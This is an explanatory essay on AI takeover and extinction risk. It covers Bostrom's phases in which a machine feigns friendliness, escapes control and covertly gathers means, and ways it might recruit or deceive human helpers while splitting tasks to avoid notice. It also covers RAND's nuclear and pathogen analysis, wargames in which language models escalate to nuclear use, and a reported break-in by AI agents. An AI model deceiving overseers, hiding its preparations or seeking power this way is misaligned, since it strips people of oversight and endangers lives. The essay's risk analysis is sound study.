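A machine that could influence people would not need a robot body, because people have hands, passwords and keys. Sotos discusses a scenario from Bostrom's 2014 book in which a superintelligence tries to cause a plague by recruiting or tricking people into doing the physical work. The machine would need a way to communicate and something to offer, such as money or a convincing story. It would also need people with useful access who did not understand what they were doing or did not object to it.

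*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are stronger evidence than a survey of opinions because participants gave up money. But this was an experiment, and persuading someone to donate is very different from persuading an engineer to disable a safety system. A deceptive machine would have an easier task in one respect, because it could ask for something that looked harmless.

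A plan that relies on many people is also easier to expose. Suppose each helper independently has a 5% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting it. The plan has a 95% chance of staying secret with one helper, but only about 36% with 20. The machine could improve its odds by dividing the work so finely that no helper saw anything odd. To prevent this, someone would have to see how the pieces fit together, such as a supplier who asks what an order is for or a bank that asks who is paying. Rules that require two people to authorise a dangerous action would also help, because the machine would have to fool both.

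### Designing and building new means

A superintelligence might also invent new equipment, but its designs would only be information until someone made the parts. Sotos notes that a superintelligence would at first have only existing peripheral systems. To build anything else, it would have to use equipment that people had connected it to, equipment it had broken into, or people it had recruited. It would therefore need some control over the physical world before its inventions could add to its power.

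The software would also need knowledge that nobody yet has. Better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments an inventor needs, and simulation can replace some of them where the theory is accurate. Other experiments would have to be done physically, and even an automated laboratory could run them only as fast as the materials allow.

Governments and companies could block this route by controlling specialised equipment and materials and by investigating large, unexplained purchases of parts or energy. These controls work best when the new technology needs something rare. They would do little against a device made from ordinary components, and nobody can list the components of a device that hasn't been invented. Sotos thinks that a superintelligence trying to kill people might not invent anything, because it could use dangerous systems that people had already built and left poorly protected.

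### Bostrom's takeover sequence

In his 2014 book Bostrom put these possibilities together into a single story. He begins with six "superpowers" that would be especially useful to a machine trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a later part of the reading guide to the book, summarises them:

| Superpower | Use in a takeover |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
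| Strategising | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support and steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Making money to pay for the takeover |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilisation. A machine that was better than any human hacker would not have the hacking superpower if the world's security teams, with their own AI systems, could together keep it out. None of the results from 2026 comes close to this standard. A machine would not need all six superpowers at the start, because skill in AI research could allow it to develop the others.

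The scenario has four phases. In the *pre-criticality* phase, researchers build a seed AI, which gradually gets better at improving itself. It still depends on them for most of its progress, so they can stop, inspect or change it.

In the *recursive self-improvement* phase, the seed AI makes most of its own improvements, which leads to an intelligence explosion. Several critics doubt that one project could get so far ahead of the others. Brundage, reviewing Bostrom's book, quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that "intelligence" means being good at many mental tasks, using many separate modules. On this view, there is no single place to improve intelligence, and Hanson sees no plausible way for one project to become more intelligent much faster than the rest of the world. If he is right, a machine with dangerous goals would face rivals of similar ability, some of them working for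 people.

In the *covert preparation* phase, the machine makes a robust long-term plan and pretends to be friendly. If it is still under human control, it escapes. The physical routes matter most in this phase, because the machine has to acquire whatever it will later use without alarming anyone. The more equipment the plan requires, the more purchases, messages and helpers people could notice.

In the *overt implementation* phase, the machine no longer needs to hide and carries out its plan. It might begin by killing people to remove opposition. Bostrom supposes that the machine is by then too strong for humans to resist successfully.

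He calls that strength a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other advantages for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that whether an agent has one depends on its situation. A weapon that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because a ruler has to withstand later attacks as well as win the first fight. A machine could therefore cause a catastrophe without a decisive strategic advantage.

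The computer scientist Ernest Davis questions whether greater intelligence would give a machine this much power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity brought humanity an enormous gain in physical power. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligence among people to a person among mice, but Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant among mice. Readers of the guide similarly argued that people owe much of their power to language, writing and knowledge accumulated over thousands of years, since the brain has changed little in the last 20,000 years.

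This is a good reason not to infer power from intelligence alone, but a weaker reason to expect an AI system to be powerless. Developers train these systems on much of what people have written, so a machine would begin with knowledge that took humanity millennia to gather, though without the farms, factories and governments that allow people to use that knowledge.

### Danger without a decisive leap

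Sotala thinks that too much of the debate has focused on this one story. He accepts the objection that every detail added to a scenario makes it less likely, but he answers that the risk is *disjunctive*, meaning that any one of several developments could lead to disaster. A story with four steps, each of which has a 50% chance of happening given the earlier ones, has about a 6% chance of coming true. But if there are four independent routes to disaster and each has a 10% chance of leading there, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 34%.

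The numbers are only illustrative, and the second result is too high if the routes share a weakness. Good monitoring, for example, would hinder a machine whether it was hacking computers or recruiting people. If the four routes always succeeded or failed together, the total risk would be 10% rather than 34%.

According to Sotala, a machine could do great damage without being superintelligent if it had "crucial capabilities", meaning enough skill in an area such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation to cause that damage. The skill required depends on how good the world's defences are. A person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had authority over a nuclear arsenal.

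The machine might also act before it was sure of winning. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of taking over if it acts now and a 50% chance if it prepares for another year, but a rival system might act first and ruin its plans. If it thinks the chance of that is more than 80%, it does better to act now. Several mediocre systems might reason this way and attack with little hope of success, doing enormous damage before people contained them. Sotala calls the power to do such damage a *major strategic advantage*, which he defines as enough of an advantage to pose a catastrophic risk to society, where a catastrophe causes at least ten million deaths.

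Ten million deaths would be horrific but not an existential catastrophe. Sotala worries that they could lead to one by weakening the institutions that would have to deal with the next dangerous system. An early, failed attack might instead frighten governments into controlling AI much more strictly, and it is hard to say in general which effect would be larger.

In another of his scenarios, machines gain control without an attack. Companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another because the systems do the work well, until machines make all the decisions and society can't manage without them. Gradual and sudden routes can also combine. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, points out that an AI that had slowly acquired a great deal of power might then find a way to become far more powerful. By then it would already have factories, money and legal authority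 that it hadn't needed to steal.

### Time, resources and cooperation

Bostrom doubts that people could reliably contain a superintelligence. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's outline of his argument, this is because the machine would probably see ways of manipulating the world that people do not. Sotos thinks this view leads to mistaken hopelessness, because a superintelligence need not be all-seeing and would not become invulnerable the moment it became intelligent.

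Sotos imagines a machine that becomes superintelligent within minutes and immediately devises a perfect plan. The plan requires something that does not yet exist, such as radio transmitters every 1,000 feet across the world. Covering only the land would take about 1.6 billion transmitters. Even at a million made and installed per day, the work would take more than four years. Sotos calls such a delay a "vulnerability window", during which people could still thwart the plan. Intelligence also doesn't guarantee safety against simpler opponents. Snakes have tiny brains, yet they bite about five million people a year and kill 100,000 of them.

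Sienicki and Sienicki reach a similar conclusion by asking what turns intelligence into power. They write effective power as

*P* = *F*(*c*, *a*, *r*, *d*, *k*; *η*)

where *c* stands for cognitive abilities, *a* for autonomy, *r* for resources, *d* for the authority that people have delegated, *k* for coordination with other people and systems, and *η* for the surrounding institutions and controls. They do not say what the function *F* is, so the formula serves as a list of things to check and cannot produce an estimate. They also stop short of claiming that a machine must have everything on the list. A system with little autonomy can do great harm if people act on its mistakes, and one action in a fragile network can start failures that spread without further help.

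Money and legal authority, unlike a stolen weapon, are useful to a machine only as long as banks, courts and workers recognise its claims. One reader of *Superintelligence 8* worried about a trading system acquiring a large share of the world's wealth, and another replied that people would close the stock markets before they tolerated that.

A vulnerability window also helps only if people use it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and intervene, although automatic limits can act before anyone understands the cause. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the possible delays. It lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A week would be a small part of the four years needed to install the transmitters,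 but far too long if the machine needed only equipment that was already connected.

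## Could it end humanity with nuclear weapons?

In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on preventing nuclear catastrophe. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. One convincing scenario would refute this, and Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team looked for one in nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change. The scenario had to kill every human being, so a collapse of civilisation that left some people alive would not count.

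The team asked whether a machine could kill everyone, not whether it would try. This avoids disputes about what a superintelligence would want, but it also means the study does not estimate how likely extinction is. Three researchers could also easily miss a plan that a superintelligence would find. This is less of a concern for nuclear weapons than for technologies nobody has invented yet, because the number of warheads is limited and cleverness cannot make each one more powerful.

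Nuclear war was the only one of the three areas the RAND team ruled out. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the full study, reports that the team found "no plausible way" for AI to overcome existing constraints and cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer thinks some people would probably survive even if a machine launched all of them.

### How a machine could start a nuclear war

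A machine could deceive the people who control nuclear weapons, take control of the weapons, or receive authority over them from a government. The RAND study divides deception into "hard" and "soft" forms. Hard deception means manipulating technical data or signals, for example to make an early-warning system show an attack that is not happening.

The main defence against a false warning is independent evidence. If satellites report missiles, officers can check whether radar detects them too, and leaders can call the other government. A machine would have to falsify several sources consistently, and perhaps imitate a person on the telephone. But these checks take time. General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the United States would have less than 15 minutes' warning of a North Korean launch (Government Executive, 2018). A country whose submarines could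 still retaliate after an attack has less reason to decide within those minutes.

A machine using soft deception might persuade leaders, over weeks or years, that an adversary is preparing to attack and that only a nuclear strike will stop it. Rival advisers and independent intelligence could correct these false beliefs. Rules that require two officers to act together would offer little protection, because they stop an officer from launching a weapon without orders, and a deceived leader's order would be genuine.

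The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 meeting at which about fifty experts discussed computer security in general. They expected AI to help defenders find and repair software flaws, but also to make impersonation and disinformation more effective. They met a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they may have been too hopeful about the defenders. But if they were right, a machine might still be able to deceive a leader long after engineers had made launch systems very hard to break into.

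To launch weapons itself, a machine would have to gain access to the systems that control them and issue commands that those systems accept. Governments can keep these systems off public networks, require secret codes and have people carry out some steps by hand. Sotos describes the long American effort to prevent unauthorised firing, which is a reason to think this route is difficult today. RAND discusses this route as a danger for a future in which nuclear safeguards are weak.

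A government could remove these obstacles by giving a machine the authority to launch, perhaps because it feared that an attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. The safeguard against this is political. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan; the exceptions are Israel and North Korea. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, the United States and Russia hold 11,133 of the world's roughly 12,512 warheads, so the statements cover at least 89% of the stockpile.

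A government could abandon such a statement in a crisis, and other countries would find it hard to check what its software was doing. The commitments also concern decisions, while a machine might only give advice. A president who chose freely among options a machine had written, after reading a summary it had prepared, would have only limited control.

AI could also make nuclear war more likely even if no machine tried to start one. According to Government Executive, a 2018 RAND report concluded that even a modest improvement in combining data about an enemy's missiles might undermine that enemy's sense of security. A country that expected to lose its missiles in a surprise attack would have a reason to build more or to fire first.

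### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested how language models behave when they advise or play national leaders. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early experiment with five models, in which eight AI agents represented different countries in a simulated 14-day crisis and chose from 27 actions. Every model tended to escalate suddenly, sometimes to nuclear use, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in when the models escalated.

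In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew the change was accidental.

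The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation. Tactical use here means limited use of nuclear weapons, for example against military targets in the disputed area. Strategic strikes are much larger attacks that could lead to all-out war.

| Model | Tactical use or above | Threat of strategic strikes or above | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
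| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so the last column represents only three cases. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in its one case. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, the model chose an extreme action and the accident rule raised it to the highest level. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

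GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A developer who tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it much more cautious than it was. However, Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. His briefings also gave one of the two powers a risk-tolerant leader, which may have encouraged escalation.

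*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision. Each advised a fictional country on the last turn of a board game. The country had nuclear weapons, and its rival had none and could not retaliate. In one version, the country was going to win even without a strike. With English prompts, GPT-5.2 and three other models still launched in all 30 runs of that version, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

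Translating the prompt into Japanese reduced Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to zero and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 53% to 13%, but made little difference to the four models that always launched when prompted in English. The language a model reasoned in seemed to matter more than the language of the prompt. In a separate test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Sonnet which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese.

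This design strongly favours launching. The prompt described an academic game, told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly about a nuclear strike.

Jensen and colleagues ran a much larger test with real countries. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 responses. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation. Threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. On average, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual policies rather than bias.

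The answers were also inconsistent. All five models agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. The questions were multiple-choice and involved no negotiation, and the researchers did not put them to human experts, so the results do not show whether the models are more aggressive than people.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments. It launched every time in Touchent's English game, almost never chose nuclear use in the multiple-choice test, and behaved very differently in Payne's games depending on the deadline. The design of a test evidently matters at least as much as the model, so we can't infer from these figures how often a model would use real weapons. They are even weaker evidence about an unfriendly superintelligence, which would start a nuclear war only if doing so served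 its goals. They are more useful as a warning about error, because a government could enter a nuclear war by mistake if it relied on a system that was neither superintelligent nor hostile.

### Would anyone survive?

Suppose a machine did gain control of every warhead. For the explosions alone to kill 8 billion people, each of the roughly 12,500 warheads would have to kill about 640,000 different people. The machine would soon run out of large cities, and much of humanity lives in towns, villages and farms too scattered to target.

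Radioactive fallout would reach people far from the explosions, but it would land unevenly, depending on wind and rain, and its radiation would weaken with time. A machine might try to poison the food supply with fallout, but Vermeer writes in Scientific American that there are not enough warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland.

Soot is a greater danger because it could kill people in countries that no weapon had hit. Smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and block sunlight for years. Crops would then fail in the cold and dark of a "nuclear winter". Vermeer's team concluded that even if a machine aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. This comparison does not show that people would survive, because a smaller disaster might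 still kill a species that depends on farming. Showing that they would also requires an estimate of how much food would be left.

Xia and colleagues published the best-known estimate in *Nature Food* in 2022. They calculated how much soot the firestorms would produce and then estimated crop production after the war, according to Rutgers' *Even a nuclear conflict between new nuclear states would decimate crop production*, an announcement by the lead researchers' university. Live Science's *'Nuclear winter' from a US-Russia conflict would wipe out 63%* reports that a full-scale war between the United States, Russia and their allies could put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere and cut global calorie production by up to 90%. More than 5 billion people, about 63% of the population, would die of famine. NTI (2023), an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, notes that most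 victims would live in countries outside the immediate destruction.

Even under this estimate, about 3 billion people would survive. Vermeer thinks that a few thousand survivors, fewer than one person in a million, could eventually revive the species. If Xia and colleagues had badly underestimated the famine and it killed 99% of people, 80 million would remain, perhaps scattered and hungry, but far more than Vermeer's minimum.

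The famine might also be much smaller. Johns Hopkins APL (2023) identifies two main uncertainties: how much material would burn and how much of the smoke would reach the stratosphere. These could make the difference between a severe nuclear winter and a moderate one, or between a moderate one and a barely noticeable one. Reisner and colleagues predict less soot and milder effects than Xia's team. A more recent crop study from Penn State, which Firstpost reported, again warns of unprecedented global famine, but it also relies on assumptions about the soot.

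The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* highlights the interests of the institutions behind this research. Many of the independent scientists whose models predict severe cooling also believe that their work makes a nuclear first strike less credible as a policy. This is a good reason for teams with different interests to test one another's models, though it does not make the results wrong.

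Survival would also depend on what people did after the war. Countries far from the targets might feed themselves if they changed what they grew. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines whether New Zealand could do this under several levels of atmospheric soot. The researchers assumed that all foreign trade would stop, even with Australia, and did not count food already waiting for export. These assumptions are harsh, but a real country might also run short of fuel and spare parts, or see public order break down.

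### Extinction or collapse

Nuclear weapons alone seem much more likely to cause a collapse than extinction. *Extinction of the human species* also concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. But a collapse would still be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition if humanity never recovered, and there is little evidence about how likely recovery would be. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) finds that researchers lack the data and models to predict precisely how a particular war would affect society. This is a reason to doubt both exact death tolls and confident claims that survivors would rebuild.

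Survivors would also be more vulnerable to later threats. RAND researchers, quoted in The Sociable, warn that a much smaller population without a functioning society might face a high risk of extinction from a later natural disaster. A machine that was still operating could be a worse danger, because it could look for the survivors.

The war might also disable the machine by destroying the power stations, factories and workers that keep computers running. A machine with a goal to pursue would therefore have a strong reason to avoid nuclear war until it could manage without people. RAND lists that ability as one of four requirements for extinction. Until then, the machine might gain more by threatening to use the weapons, if controlling people was enough for its purposes.

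RAND also assumes roughly today's stockpile. Governments had more than 70,000 warheads at the peak in the 1980s, almost six times as many as now, and a machine that controlled enough mines, reactors and factories could build that many again. But a machine with that much industrial power, and nobody able to stop it, would be an existential threat even without the extra warheads.

A machine could also combine nuclear weapons with an engineered pathogen. According to RAND, the pathogen might not have to stay more than 99% lethal to end humanity if nuclear weapons then struck the places where the survivors lived.

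## Could it end humanity with engineered pathogens?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts engineered pathogens, which copy themselves and spread from person to person, with conventional weapons, whose effects stay local. A machine with a contagious pathogen would therefore not need a separate weapon for every city, as it would with nuclear warheads. The RAND team ruled out extinction by nuclear war but could not rule out extinction by disease.

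### Why many writers rank biology first

Besides contagion, Sotos gives two reasons for ranking biotechnology high among the systems a hostile machine might use. It needs no heavy industry, whereas a nuclear weapon requires large plants to produce its fuel. It also has enormous public support, because most people who develop it are trying to reduce sickness. A government can keep bomb-grade uranium away from almost everyone without depriving the public of much, but restricting biologists' equipment and training as tightly would mean giving up vaccines and cancer drugs.

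Dangerous knowledge is just as hard to separate from useful knowledge. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, expects AI to speed up drug discovery and improve personalised medicine, but warns that the same tools can reduce the expertise, time and money needed to make a biological weapon. Sotos gives the example of software that drug companies use to predict harmful side effects, which has to contain some information about what harms people.

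An attacker may also have the advantage of time, because a microbe can spread widely before anyone has a safe and effective treatment. Scientists developed covid-19 vaccines unusually quickly, but Sotos warns against assuming that every disease would be as easy to fight. Defenders will have AI too. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of government money, to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

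A contagious disease could kill the people who release it, along with their families and allies, which gives human attackers a reason for restraint. A machine would not share that reason because software cannot catch the disease.

### From a design to a pandemic

The biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that a pathogen in a laboratory is not yet a weapon. An attacker has to design or obtain the pathogen, produce it and release it. It then has to persist until it reaches people who are trying to avoid it. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-Enabled Biological Threats* notes that AI may lower the barriers more at some stages than at others.

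A superintelligence would probably have its greatest advantage in designing pathogens, because design is largely a matter of handling information. Sotos describes design as a search through an astronomical number of possible genomes, nearly all of them useless to an attacker. A designer with a better understanding of biology can reject more of them without an experiment. A superintelligence might understand far more than any biologist, and it could combine the knowledge of specialists who rarely talk to one another.

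Some of the knowledge a superintelligence would need might not exist yet. Nobody has a complete theory of how a new organism would behave in the human body, so the machine would have to run slow physical experiments. Laboratory results might also not hold in a real population, and if the machine tested this on people, doctors might notice.

A superintelligence's lack of hands would matter most in production. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet biological weapon that one institute designed and a factory in Kazakhstan was supposed to produce. The factory received detailed instructions and samples, but production took five years. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. They then needed three years of experiments to adapt the process to the factory's equipment, expertise and local conditions, and the resulting weapon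 differed from the original. Both the Soviet and American programmes also had contamination problems that they sometimes could not solve.

A superintelligence could shorten some of these delays. Unlike the visiting scientists, it could watch every instrument at once, notice faults early and advise each worker continuously. It would still need workers or robots, a suitable laboratory and materials.

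To release a pathogen, the machine would need people or vehicles in the right places. It might coordinate a release in many countries better than any human group could, but each additional place would require more transport and more helpers, any of whom might expose the plan. A contagious pathogen would reduce this difficulty because it would mostly spread on its own. It would also shorten the "vulnerability window" that Sotos describes, since an attacker would not have to make enough for everyone on Earth before the harm began.

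After the release, people would stay apart, close borders and look for treatments. The pathogen would change as it spread, and natural selection favours variants that spread well, whether or not they kill as reliably as the original. A superintelligence might interfere with the response, for instance by spreading false information, but it could not retrieve the pathogen and correct its design.

### RAND's estimate of the survivors

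Even an extremely lethal disease might leave enough people to continue the species. Vermeer calculates in Scientific American that a pathogen killing 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and he considers a few thousand enough for recovery. A disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of 8 billion people to leave only 5,000.

No natural plague has come close to this. But Vermeer's team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably be designed with nearly total lethality, and that AI could be used to spread them quickly around the world. The claim about lethality is less certain than the arithmetic about survivors, because it is an expert judgement about organisms that nobody has made.

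The team regards isolated communities as the main obstacle to extinction. Even a disease that killed everyone it infected would leave 8 million survivors if one person in a thousand avoided infection. Some communities are already remote, and others would cut themselves off once they understood the danger. They might run short of food, fuel or medicine, but only a few would have to last until it was safe to come out for humanity to survive.

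According to the full study, which The Sociable quotes, AI would therefore have to take further action to spread the disease to these communities or kill them some other way. By then, as after a nuclear war, it might have lost the people who kept it running. RAND expects that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

RAND therefore lists requirements for extinction that go well beyond biological skill. The machine would need to have the goal of causing extinction, control the necessary physical systems, and be able to persuade people, avoid detection, and survive without human maintainers. RAND could not determine whether the pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk.

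Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that a machine would not need to hurry once people had permanently lost control. This is a good objection to the assumption that it must find every survivor before its power fails. But the reply supposes that the machine has already taken control and can maintain itself, so the pathogen would not be what defeated humanity. If the machine needed a pathogen to gain control, losing the people who maintain it would still be a serious problem.

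The RAND team also concluded that extinction would not happen by accident in any of its scenarios. But an accidental or badly planned release could kill enough people to bring down governments and industries.

### What existing AI systems can do

AI can already help to design simple viruses. Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation, said in August 2026 that AI had helped to compose a complete, working genome for the first time, according to Hindustan Times. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infected and killed bacteria. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) stresses that these viruses do not infect humans but calls the result a powerful warning sign. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on the subject, argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026) that there is still time to build defences.

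The experiment is good evidence that software can write a working genome, but much weaker evidence that it could design a human pandemic. Researchers can test many viruses on bacteria in a dish, but they can't test a human pathogen the same way on human populations. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist interviewed by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is enthusiastic about designing small organisms that outperform natural ones, but calls this a "very narrow subdomain of biology".

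Language models have also become good at answering questions about biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026), beginners who could use language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those who had only the internet. The beginners with language models also did better than experts on three of the four tests that had expert results.

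A trial in a real laboratory gave a very different result. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together imitated the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the work, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

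The main outcome was completing the three central tasks, which four people with language models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) did. This difference could easily be due to chance. The models seemed to help more with growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with them and 55.3% without. People with models also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

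Because there were few successes, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Access might therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success, made no difference or helped quite a lot, but a very large benefit was unlikely.

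The trial was also less sensitive than planned. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the central tasks. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and the trial did not connect them to tools that automate laboratory work.

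Some of the trial's conditions made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials or set up the equipment. They also did the tasks separately and did not have to combine them into one continuous process. More realistic conditions would probably have made their results worse, though better models might have improved them.

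### The dispute over hands-on know-how

The laboratory result seems to support the view that biology depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to write down. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that tacit knowledge is overrated as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive, and to past efforts to document laboratory procedures in detail. They also questioned three language models from 2024 and concluded that the models could already guide a motivated person through work relevant to biological weapons.

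Their case studies show that a determined person can sometimes learn difficult technical work without a teacher. But chemistry is an imperfect guide to biology, because living material can die, change or become contaminated. The conversations with the models are evidence that software can describe the work correctly, but not that a beginner could carry it out, which is what Hong and colleagues tested.

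Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees, arguing that written instructions contain only what their writers could put into words, and that a beginner cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong. Teams also develop knowledge that no single member has, and it tends to disappear when they separate. She notes that secret programmes are especially bad at building such knowledge, because hiding the work makes it harder for people to learn from one another.

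SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later studied the trial participants' conversations with the models. *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, from Homeland Security News Wire, reports that they found the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so more than a lack of tacit knowledge was holding the beginners back. This counts against the claim that the models' advice was already good enough. It also means that beginners might do better with more accurate models, even if their manual skills did not improve.

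*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge: bodily skill, such as handling a pipette; tricks that people could put into words but rarely write down; and knowledge that comes from combining several fields. It suggests that AI might do little about bodily skill but could lower the other two barriers. A superintelligence would plausibly be very good at combining fields, so Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that no individual can hold all the necessary knowledge applies less strongly to it. Her point about local conditions still applies, because general knowledge would not reveal what was wrong with the water or equipment in a particular building, and a superintelligence would have to measure them.

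### Experts and automated laboratories

A machine could avoid relying on unskilled people by working through those who already had the skills. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, quoted in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, says AI amplifies the expertise of experienced researchers who use it but does not remove the need for that expertise. No published laboratory trials appear to measure this effect. In one of Anthropic's planning exercises, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, but none of their plans was fully workable.

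Anthropic judges such risks against two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and outsiders cannot easily check its conclusions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that secrecy and legal limits on testing leave the real effect of AI on biological weapons unclear. Those restrictions are sensible, but because of them the public evidence may understate or overstate the danger.

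Automated laboratories could replace some skilled laboratory workers. AI agents can now plan experiments, operate biological software and some laboratory equipment, and analyse the results. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that AI had improved a laboratory procedure, but AI systems still largely rely on people for physical experiments. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent independently starting a biological weapons project, obtaining biological materials or running unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous organism.

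More automation would weaken the protection that comes from needing hands-on laboratory skill, because robots do not need years of practice. It would also let an AI run more experiments at once. The AI would still depend on deliveries, repairs and the laboratory's owner, who could inspect the instructions sent to the robots. Suppliers could also screen orders for synthetic DNA. These checks would be less reliable against a superintelligence that could falsify records or make each order look innocent, so some checks would require people to examine the physical materials.

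### Why tests on beginners are a poor guide

Researchers study beginners mainly because they are worried about terrorists. For example, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses capability test results to estimate the risk of attacks. It considers what would happen if AI raised the share of science graduates who could make certain pathogens by ten percentage points. This is a reasonable way to study human misuse, but it measures what a person can do with AI's help rather than what a superintelligence could do acting on its own plan.

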